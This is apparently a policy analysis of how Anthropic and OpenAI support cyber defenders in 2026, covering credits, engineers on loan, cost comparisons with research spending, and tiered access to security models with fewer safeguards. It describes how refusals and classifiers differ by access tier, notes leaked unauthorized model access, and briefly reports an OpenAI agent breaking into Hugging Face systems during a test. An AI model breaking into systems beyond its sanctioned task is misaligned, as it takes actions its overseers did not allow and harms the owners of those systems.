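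But they would have to do the triage. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports before they go out, so some will be wrong, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000. Some projects may still benefit. Several organisations had asked Anthropic for everything its models had found in their software, including unreviewed findings, because real flaws stay open while reports wait for human review. The sign-up requirement protects maintainers who don't want unreviewed reports, and it is an improvement on the unrequested reports that overwhelmed curl. Pixread's two volunteers could still lose a Saturday to a false alarm that took Anthropic only some computing to produce.

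### Engineers on loan

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on the same day as OSS Scanner, addresses the labour shortage more directly. It offers Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that protect operational technology, the controllers and industrial networks that run power grids, water systems and transport (Anthropic, 2026). Operators often can't shut this equipment down to patch it, so known flaws may remain unfixed for years. Anthropic concedes that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

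Anthropic's engineers work through 11 founding partners rather than directly with operators such as a town's waterworks. The partners are consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC, security companies such as Dragos and CrowdStrike, and equipment makers such as Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. They use Anthropic's help to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. This is sensible because Rockwell's staff, for example, know what happens when a Rockwell controller restarts, and Anthropic's engineers probably don't. But it favours operators that can already afford such suppliers. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn which methods work.

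Lending engineers costs the developer much more, relative to the announced value, than giving credits. The developer can serve a model to thousands of users at once for well below list price, but an engineer who spends a month at a power company is unavailable for other work. Engineers also reduce *t*, the hours the recipient's own staff need for each finding. In the worked example, reducing *t* was the only change that helped the utility.

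It is unclear whether the programme is free. Johnson describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's defensive programmes in general as free, but Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic did not specify whether partners will get free access to models or who will pay for the computing. Sabin adds that nobody has explained how partners will test fixes without disrupting a utility's operations. The extent of Anthropic's separate work with American state governments is also unclear. Constantin reports that the company has given models and technical support to more than half of the states, while Johnson reports only that it has offered them, and some offers may have gone unused.

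### Charity, marketing or both

The charitable explanation for credits and subsidised services is that developers are lending a scarce tool to people who cannot afford it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that infrastructure organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. Credits are also the fastest help developers can provide. OpenAI can open an account for a rural utility in a day, whereas hiring and training a security engineer might take a year.

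The commercial explanation is that credits work like a free trial. A recipient learns one company's tools and builds them into its routines, then has to pay the list price when the credits run out. ERP Today argues that Glasswing ties major institutions to Anthropic's models and tools, and notes that news of its expansion arrived alongside Anthropic's confidential filing for a public share offering. The developer also gets information, since OpenAI expects participants to help it learn from real-world use, and good publicity, which OpenAI needed in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The timing is weak evidence that publicity motivated the pledge, because attacks on American water systems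 had also come shortly before it.

The charge of dependence is weakest for the large companies that ERP Today names. Google develops rival models of its own. Cisco and JPMorganChase were on OpenAI's list of participants nine days after Glasswing began, as were three other Glasswing launch partners, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. A company that works with both suppliers can move its spending between them. A utility whose one part-time engineer has learned one tool would find this much harder, although it depends on what the engineer uses the tool for. A patch that results from a scan keeps working whichever model found the flaw. A monitoring system like Socket's needs a model every day, so if the credits ended, its operator would have to pay, switch models or shut it down.

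Each explanation fits some pledges better than others. Apple and JPMorganChase can pay for scans, so financial need doesn't explain why Anthropic gave them credits. A better justification is that the launch partners' code runs on a great many machines, and free use may have got them started sooner. Small water utilities are unlikely ever to become important customers, so publicity or a sincere wish to protect the water supply explains the $1 billion pledge better than future sales do. OpenAI may have chosen security companies for the $10 million because they are good customers, or because they are among the few recipients with enough expertise to turn credits into fixes.

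Records of who received how much would help distinguish a safety motive from a sales motive, especially if they also showed what each recipient could have afforded and how many fixes it installed. A developer that mainly wants safer systems would put credits where they lead to additional fixes, even if those recipients will never buy anything. It would also not mind whose model found a flaw, so it might contribute to a shared fund that lets a utility choose among suppliers, or give cash that the utility could spend on a rival's model or an engineer. But offering only its own credits is weaker evidence of a sales motive than it looks, because a developer can supply its own models for much less than it would pay for a competitor's.

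The renewals will be better evidence for or against the commercial explanation. That explanation will be much weaker if developers extend free use for volunteers and small utilities that bring in no revenue. Renewing only for growing accounts, or letting the offers lapse once the news coverage has faded, would support it. OpenAI's six-month offer ends in early March 2027, when the company will have to decide what to charge small utilities that want to keep using Daybreak.

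## How the support compares with spending on AI capabilities

Accountants call a sum material if knowing about it could change an investor's decision. Support for defenders can be material in two ways. It may be sizeable compared with what a developer spends on making its models more capable (its capability spending), which would suggest that the company is giving something up. Or it may cover a good part of what the defensive work costs, which matters more to Pixread's maintainers. Support can be material in only one of these ways. A $10,000 grant could pay for the whole Pixread repair and be a negligible expense for Anthropic, while a developer could give away a tenth of its budget and still leave most flaws unfixed.

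The two tests are the size of the support as a percentage of capability spending and the percentage of the defensive work's cost that it covers. Neither has an agreed threshold. For the first, 1 percent seems lenient, since a large company could double or drop a smaller item without changing its plans. For the second, 10 percent is reasonable, because below that defenders still have to find nearly all the money elsewhere.

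### The share of capability spending

Research and development expense is the best available measure of capability spending. It normally includes researchers' pay and the computing they use, and leaves out the computing that serves customers. R&D World, the trade magazine that published Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), puts Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. At that rate the company would spend about $19.5 billion in a year, and its pledge of up to $100 million in credits would be

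$100 million ÷ $19.5 billion = 0.5%.

Adding the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund and Anthropic's $5.5 million in cash gifts raises the share to 0.7%. The cash alone is 0.03%.

OpenAI does not publish accounts, but its audited figures for 2025 leaked. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The Financial Times verified the documents, and Fortune (2026) gives the same total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is 5.2% of the 2025 research figure, but OpenAI made the pledge in September 2026, when it was surely spending more. If research spending grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, it would reach about $47 billion. The pledge would be 2.1% of that, and the earlier $10 million in credits would be 0.02%.

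So on announced values OpenAI passes the lenient test and Anthropic does not. Other denominators give almost any answer one might want.

| Pledge | Compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $100 million | Its computing and infrastructure, 2023 | $433 million | 23% |
| | Its capital spending, first half of 2026 | $482 million | 21% |
| | Its computing for training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 2.4% |
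| | Its computing and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | About $19 billion | 0.5% |
| | All its operating expenses, January to September 2026 | About $34.5 billion | 0.3% |
| | Its future spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, $1 billion | Its research payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.59 billion | 9.4% |
| | Its research and development, 2025 | $19.18 billion | 5.2% |
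| | All its costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 2.9% |

The pledge looks generous next to Anthropic's capital spending of $482 million only because the company has mostly rented its computers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was so surprised by the figure that he checked it twice. Anthropic's spending commitments of $895.4 billion, in contrast, make the pledge look too small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes that figure from the company's amended stock-market filing and notes that most of it is for computing and infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that some of the contracts last 20 years, so comparing the total with a one-year pledge is not very informative.

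Computing costs are more useful, but they mix research with serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter. The reported filing figures do not separate the two uses. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to put Anthropic's computing costs at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took about 60%. That share is probably lower now because Anthropic's sales have grown so much. If it were still 60%, the $100 million would be 0.9% of Anthropic's spending on research computing in the first nine months of 2026.

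The date of the comparison matters nearly as much as the choice of denominator. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's computing bill is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. A fixed pledge's share of Anthropic's computing bill therefore falls by three-quarters in a year. In 2023, $100 million would have been almost a quarter of that bill, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent that much about every 22 hours.

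Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts on new models, together with contract discounts, took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, six times the credits it promised to Glasswing's participants. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter for matching its employees' donations to charity. Some of those donations may reach security nonprofits, but even 1% of the matching money would exceed all the cash Anthropic has given to open-source bodies. The company can evidently afford to give far more than it has given to defenders.

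### The $740 billion comparison

The smallest percentages come from the capital plans of the largest technology companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four add up to $740 billion, so

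$100 million ÷ $740 billion = 0.014%, and $1 billion ÷ $740 billion = 0.14%.

These percentages compare pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI with spending by four other companies. Not all of that $740 billion is spent on AI capabilities. Much of it pays for data centres that rent computing to other businesses, and some of Amazon's share goes on warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Adding Anthropic's costs to the total would count some chips twice, once when Amazon, Google or Microsoft buys them and again when Anthropic rents them.

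It is fairer to compare each company's gifts with its own capital spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably gave $2.5 million each to the joint open-source gift of March 2026, between 0.001% and 0.0015% of each company's planned capital spending. As a cash expense, the gift is too small to have affected their plans for data centres. The comparison leaves out the work their own staff do to find flaws, which may help defenders far more than the gift does.

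### List price against list price

The percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI are flawed because they divide credits counted at list price by research spending counted at cost. A developer's own researchers also use its models, and its research budget would look much larger if it charged itself list price for that use.

Counting the credits at what they cost the developers to provide gives a lower estimate of the support. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion on sales of $13.07 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of sales, which is near the top of Anthropic's range of 15 to 58 cents. If OpenAI's costs are still similar and defenders use the whole $1 billion in credits, the pledge will cost it about $570 million, or 1.2% of its estimated $47 billion in research spending for 2026. If defenders use half of the credits, the share drops to 0.6%. Anthropic's $100 million would cost it 0.08%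 to 0.3% of a year's research spending. On this basis, OpenAI passes the 1% test only if defenders use nearly all of its credits.

The other correction is to value the researchers' use at list price. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. At that rate, the $1 billion pledge would cover about 417,000 researcher-days, so it could give about 3,200 defenders the same daily use for six months (about 130 working days). Anthropic's $100 million could do the same for about 320 people.

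This comparison is the most favourable to the developers. For every 1,000 researchers working at the median rate, OpenAI uses about $312 million of AI in six months, so the billion dollars pledged to defenders may well match the value of all the AI its research staff use as a tool in that time. The average researcher probably uses more than the median, because a few people run very large jobs, so the comparison makes the pledge look slightly more generous than it is. It also appears to leave out the computing OpenAI uses to train new models, which the company does not charge itself for by the token.

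The gap remains wide for individual defenders. The water utility in the earlier example had time to use only $16,000 of credits in six months. The median OpenAI researcher uses that much in less than seven working days.

### What the defensive work would cost

For the second test, the denominator has to be a bill for a definite amount of work. Anthropic's searches produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, which makes a convenient batch. Suppose that *F* findings need triage, which takes *t* hours each, and that a share *q* of them are real and need *r* hours of repair each. If an hour of skilled work costs *w*, the labour costs

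*F* × *w* × (*t* + *qr*).

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of an information security analyst at about $125,000 a year in May 2024. Benefits and payroll taxes add perhaps 40%, which brings the employer's cost to about $175,000 a year, or $90 an hour. Somebody who knows an old encryption library well would cost more.

The hours needed per finding are harder to estimate. Alpha-Omega's plan for its 26 resident engineers implies 3.7 hours per finding, false alarms included, if they work 40 hours a week on nothing else. Stenberg's account of curl, where an assessment takes hours to days, suggests a slower pace. A more cautious estimate allows a day to triage each finding and a week to repair each real one, including tests, fixes for older versions and the advisory. That comes to 18 hours per finding if a quarter of the findings are real, as in the earlier example, and 48 if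 all of them are.

| Assumption | Hours per finding | Labour for 29,000 findings | Share that $15.7 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega's planned pace | 3.7 | $9.7 million | All of it |
| A day to triage, a week to repair, a quarter real | 18 | $47 million | 33% |
| A day to triage, a week to repair, all real | 48 | $125 million | 13% |

The last column uses the $15.7 million in cash that companies have pledged to open-source bodies and maintainers. That cash meets the one-tenth test in all three cases, though only just in the worst case. The actual share is somewhat lower because the Apache and Python gifts also pay for other work. If only half of the cash goes to triage and repair, the share in the middle case is about 17%, and the worst case fails the test.

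Anthropic's staff, however, had already reviewed about 6,000 of the findings. If each review took a day, the work would be worth $4.3 million, slightly more than the company's April donations. It seems odd that nobody counts this work in the announced totals, since developers who triage findings spare maintainers a task they would still have to do if given only credits.

Model use is a much smaller problem. If drafting and checking a patch took $500 of credits for every finding, real or not, the batch would use $14.5 million at list price. Anthropic's pledge alone would cover that almost seven times. Credits are therefore plentiful for this work, but cash is scarce or barely sufficient, depending on how many hours the repairs take.

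The balance gets worse if defenders use the credits. OpenAI's $1 billion could produce two million findings, which would cost $720 million to check and fix, even at an optimistic average of four hours each. The cash gifts would cover 2% of that, and defenders would in effect have to contribute the rest in labour. Open-source charities would not bear all of it, because many of the recipients are companies and public bodies with their own staff.

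None of these sums includes the cost of installing patches. If each of the 20,000 firms that use Pixread spends one hour on the update, the staff time costs $1.8 million in total, for a flaw that cost $10,000 to repair. An estimate of the need that included installation would be many times larger than the figures in the table, and the support would be negligible by comparison.

### Should developers give a fixed share?

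Some researchers have argued that companies should spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, whatever the need. In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It argued that society was spending enormous sums on making AI more powerful and very little on making it safe. A revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the one-third figure, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and included tools against AI-enabled cyberattacks in the research it called for. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also called for a third in its statements of October 2023 and March 2024.

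A third of Anthropic's research spending for the first half of 2026 would be $3.2 billion, and a third of OpenAI's for 2025 would be $6.4 billion. Support for defenders is far below either sum, but the proposed third would also cover work on making models honest, testing them for dangerous abilities and understanding how they reason, much of which developers do in-house. The research totals don't separate this work from other research, so they don't show how close either company comes to meeting the proposal.

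Spending the whole third on fixing software would not make sense either. At 18 hours per finding and $90 an hour, triage and repair cost $1,620, so $3.2 billion would cover about two million findings every six months. That would take around 37,000 people working full-time, while Alpha-Omega has 26 engineers. The proposal works better as a rule for safety research as a whole than as a target for cyber defence.

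OpenAI tried a fixed share on a smaller scale in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept such a promise unless it publishes both the total that the share is based on and how much it has provided.

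#### Does capability spending already help defenders?

The first reply to the proposal is that general research also builds the tools that defenders use. This is largely true, since Anthropic could not have found 29,000 candidates with the models it had in 2023. Better models could also make triage cheaper. Cutting it from eight hours per finding to four would save about $10 million on Anthropic's batch and $720 million on two million findings. A developer might reasonably decide that improving automatic triage does more good than another grant.

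But attackers benefit from the same research. If a developer counts part of its capability spending as support for defenders because its models find flaws, it should also count part as support for attackers, who can use a similar model to write exploits. It matters which side gains more, and the size of the research budget doesn't show that. And if capability spending protected defenders by itself, Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale or to give anyone credits.

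Triage work may not fall either, as curl's experience with better reports suggests. A model that finds twice as many real flaws but doesn't help fix them gives maintainers more work. The argument is therefore strong for research aimed at triage and patching, but weak for capability spending in general.

#### Does the ratio say anything about need?

The second reply is that the need for defence depends on how many flaws there are and what they cost to fix, not on how much a developer spends on chips. If Anthropic halved its research budget tomorrow, its support would look twice as generous, but Pixread would have just as many flaws and no more patches. The first test is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how well defenders are doing.

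The two are still related, because more capable models bring more flaws to light and so create work for maintainers. The available figures differ on how fast that work is growing. New entries in the CVE catalogue rose to 2.25 times the earlier number in a year, while Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. On that evidence, support set at a fixed share of spending would soon exceed the need. However, the monthly reports and enquiries OpenSSL receives rose almost eightfold. That figure comes from a single project, but it may be the better guide to maintainers' workload, because the catalogue counts only confirmed flaws and maintainers also have to deal with duplicate and mistaken reports.

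Anthropic could afford to pay for all the labour on its 29,000 findings. In the middle case, this would cost $47 million, or about 0.5% of the company's research spending in the first half of 2026. In the worst case, it would cost 1.3%. A sum this small for a frontier developer could be decisive for the people who maintain the software.

Instead of promising a third of its budget, a developer could promise to cover the labour for each finding it sends to a volunteer project, either with its own staff or with cash. This support would rise and fall with the work its models create. Pixread's maintainers would know that a report comes with help or with money for their time. But each report would cost the developer money, so it might leave real flaws unreported. To prevent this, the promise would need a deadline for the developer to report what it finds.

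## Who gets early or less restricted models

Developers decide separately whether a defender gets a model early, whether that model has fewer safeguards, and what the defender pays. Paying is not enough to get a defender access to the strongest models for security work. OpenAI, for example, warns customers that no contract or purchase guarantees a place in Daybreak.

Less restricted access means using a model with some of its protections against misuse switched off. It can come without early access or a discount. Glasswing's launch partners got Claude Mythos Preview early and with credits. A city that buys OpenAI's Blue tier at half price gets a discount and fewer safeguards on models the public already uses. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's checks gets fewer safeguards but no discount.

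### What ordinary models refuse

Developers restrict some security work because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, as OpenAI noted when it launched trusted access. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can block or divert a request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Lawfare, and differ only in these guardrails. When a Fable user asked about cybersecurity, the guardrails passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Mythos had far fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing members could use it.

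Ordinary models still do a lot of security work. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use Claude to review code, find flaws in their own software, patch known problems and sort alerts. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. One of Pixread's maintainers could therefore get help finding the missing size check and writing the patch, but might be blocked when asking for the altered picture needed in triage to prove the flaw is real.

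OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' answers change with the user's approved level of access. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the least restricted version, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on the practice server.

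OpenAI later measured the difference on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login, and reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Out of every 1,000 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 15 with its normal safeguards and 20 with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber would complete 573, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, would complete 950. Blue barely helps with these requests because it removes OpenAI's outer screening but leaves the model's own trained refusals, while the Cyber models had further training to refuse less. The test doesn't measure Blue's value well, though, because most of Blue's users want help with malware analysis or checking a patch.

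### How a developer checks an applicant

Suppose that the firm whose researcher found the Pixread flaw wants to use Claude for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. In December 2026 the process in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* runs as follows:

1. An administrator of the firm's account applies once for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also shows photo identification and may have to take a live selfie.
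2. The firm describes its security work and chooses one of three tiers. Exploit development and penetration testing need the middle one, Red Team Access.
3. It attests that it has certain protections, including sign-in methods that resist phishing, devices under its own control and background checks on staff.
4. It supplies evidence of its trade, such as a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation in the firm's name. A small firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.
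5. Anthropic reviews the application. Its target is two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer. For the lowest tier the target is two days.
6. The administrator switches on access for named staff, up to 75 people.
7. Anthropic keeps data on how they use the model so that it can look for misuse, unless the firm already has an exemption. It can narrow or withdraw the access at any time.

To test clients' systems, the firm then needs a separate approval, because the ordinary grant covers only its own code and equipment.

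These checks are better at establishing who the firm is than what it will do. Anthropic can look up a registration number or an accreditation, but it takes the firm's word for the background checks and the description of its work. Monitoring after approval is the main protection against an applicant who lies. Some requests are prohibited at every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. Anthropic admits that its classifiers will still block some permitted work.

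OpenAI puts more emphasis on account security. An individual must be an adult on a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, after which they can no longer sign in with a password. The inconvenience is justified because anyone who took over an approved account would get the same reduced safeguards as its owner. Approval takes effect only when somebody turns Daybreak on. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user has to do this before making the request.

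Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this was in the programme's first weeks, before Anthropic added the more demanding tiers.

### Anthropic's widening circle

When Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations in April 2026, it said that Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more that spring, but the White House blocked the proposal for several weeks, according to The Next Web.

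On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose them based on how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among them.

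A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5. Security professionals outside Glasswing could join the Cyber Verification Program, which had started in mid-April but covered only Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

In August Anthropic let business customers run its scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. On 6 October the company reorganised the verification programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest.

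### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI started with more people and a less dangerous model. Its February pilot let users verify their identity to get fewer refusals, with an invitation-only level for those who needed more access. By mid-April OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

In May the scheme had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model. An updated version in June was slightly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that it reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

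OpenAI also launched a partner programme in June that let companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products and services for their customers. Until then, approved companies had mostly used its cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels into Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could use the models in work for clients.

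OpenAI's partner programme, now called the Daybreak Defense Network, offers two routes. In a product integration, a partner builds the model into a tool with a fixed purpose. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness in a customer's systems. Anthropic has similar categories but approves each service or product separately.

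### The arrangements in December 2026

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Newest models with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
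| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

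Blue users can run OpenAI's newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, but only on OpenAI's older ones. This is surprising because Anthropic started with the smaller group.

Google, one of Glasswing's launch partners, also distributes Anthropic's models, and approved customers can use all three of Anthropic's tiers through Google's cloud.

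### A small group or every verified defender?

The two companies disagreed openly in the spring of 2026. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that some people wanted to restrict advanced cyber capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners", and that responsible access for trusted defenders was better (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*).

Anthropic based its case for a small group on the claim that Mythos would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Security leaders disputed a similar claim about Fable in June, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the work that had caused alarm. But Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised them, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such work into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's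 claim about Mythos was therefore reasonable at the time.

On 2 June, Anthropic also argued that nobody had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Despite this, it released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that were strong but not precise. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, conceded to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that these safeguards would divert some legitimate security work. Defenders therefore still need a separate scheme.

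Another premise was that a few organisations could protect many people because their code is so widely used. This is true of operating systems, but a patch from Microsoft does not fix a badly configured controller at a waterworks. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the strongest tools. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled the 25 places that the top tier now allows, only about 5,000 people would have them.

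Finally, the plan assumed that limiting access to a small group would keep the model away from attackers. Access leaked at least once, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Computerworld, which said an unauthorized group had been using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) found that none of its notable misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos, except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on its outputs). This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Because Fable was open to the public, the finding also supports strong safeguards as much as it supports restricting access.

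OpenAI argued that holding a model back would delay defenders without denying attackers much. Attackers were already using AI, and OpenAI expected many capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The objection is that this argument depends on how far ahead the model is, since restricting one that is a year ahead of anything attackers can get denies them a great deal.

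OpenAI also assumed that a developer can verify who users are even when it cannot tell what they intend. A verified user can still be dishonest, lose control of an account or give in to government pressure. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "from misuse or misalignment", but said it considered wide access worth those risks. It has added hardware keys and monitoring, which reduce the risk from stolen accounts more than from dishonest users.

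The last premise was that identity checks can reach far more defenders than hand-picking partners can. They have reached more, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical systems. AppSec Santa quotes TechCrunch's headline that OpenAI did so "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos".

Much of the disagreement came from the models each company had at the time. In April Anthropic had a model well ahead of the public ones, while OpenAI's cyber model was a more permissive version of a public one. When OpenAI built a model that it rated "critical" for hacking ability, its approach became more like Anthropic's. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked exploit creation at launch and promised Daybreak users more advanced functions later. Limiting access to a small group makes sense while a model is far ahead of what attackers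 have, but the case for it weakens as rivals catch up. Judging that gap is hard, and each company has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios points out that selective access also lets the companies sell powerful models they could not safely sell to everyone.

### Who counts as a defender?

Penetration testers are paid to break into systems, so their requests look like an attacker's. The owner's consent makes the work defensive, and both companies require testers to have it. They cannot easily check for consent on each request, so they check the tester's employer instead. Neither company lets individuals apply for its penetration-testing tier, which excludes self-employed testers without a registered business.

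Pixread's maintainers are defenders, and each could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a passport and a paid plan. But Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel access. It could therefore refuse an honest volunteer who lives in a country whose government can force residents to hand over their accounts, and Pixread's users would be less safe. Anthropic's caution is still reasonable, because a government that seized the account would use it to attack.

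The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. It had access to Mythos in April, according to Computerworld, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is civilian defence, did not. Anthropic's October rules are more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Government red teams can apply if someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. That rule sets the right limit, but an outside company would struggle to enforce it inside a secret agency.

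A small water utility is clearly a defender, but the schemes suit it poorly. It serves far fewer than 100 million people, so it would not have met Glasswing's criterion, and Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. The utility could get Defense Access or Blue, but its one engineer has little time to use either. A managed service would suit it better, if the utility could pay for one, because the provider's staff would run the model and review the results.

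### Who was left out

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA lacked Mythos Preview, even though the agency helps secure systems ranging from banks to power plants. In June the agency was about to get access, but Defense One (2026) reports that federal technology leaders complained privately that the White House had given poor guidance on using the model to scan for flaws.

European institutions complained more publicly. Payment Expert (2026) understood that the group testing Mythos in the spring included no institution based in Europe. No European government had the model either, and euro-area finance ministers met to discuss this. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Anthropic did not attend a 6 May European Parliament hearing on the model's risks, citing short notice. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with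 governments, took the opportunity to write to the European Commission, and by June OpenAI had partnerships with EU institutions and seven countries, including France, Germany and Japan.

On 7 July the European Central Bank gave euro-area banks four months to plan for AI-enabled attacks. Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that the banks were still excluded from Mythos. They could prepare with other models but could not test their own systems against Mythos, the model that most worried their regulator.

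Commercial rivals have a different complaint, which is that a security company with early access can offer its customers something they cannot. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The partner programmes increase this advantage by giving the chosen companies a product to sell. Both developers now have published criteria and an open application process for their main tiers, which at least give other companies a chance to get access.

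### The June 2026 suspension

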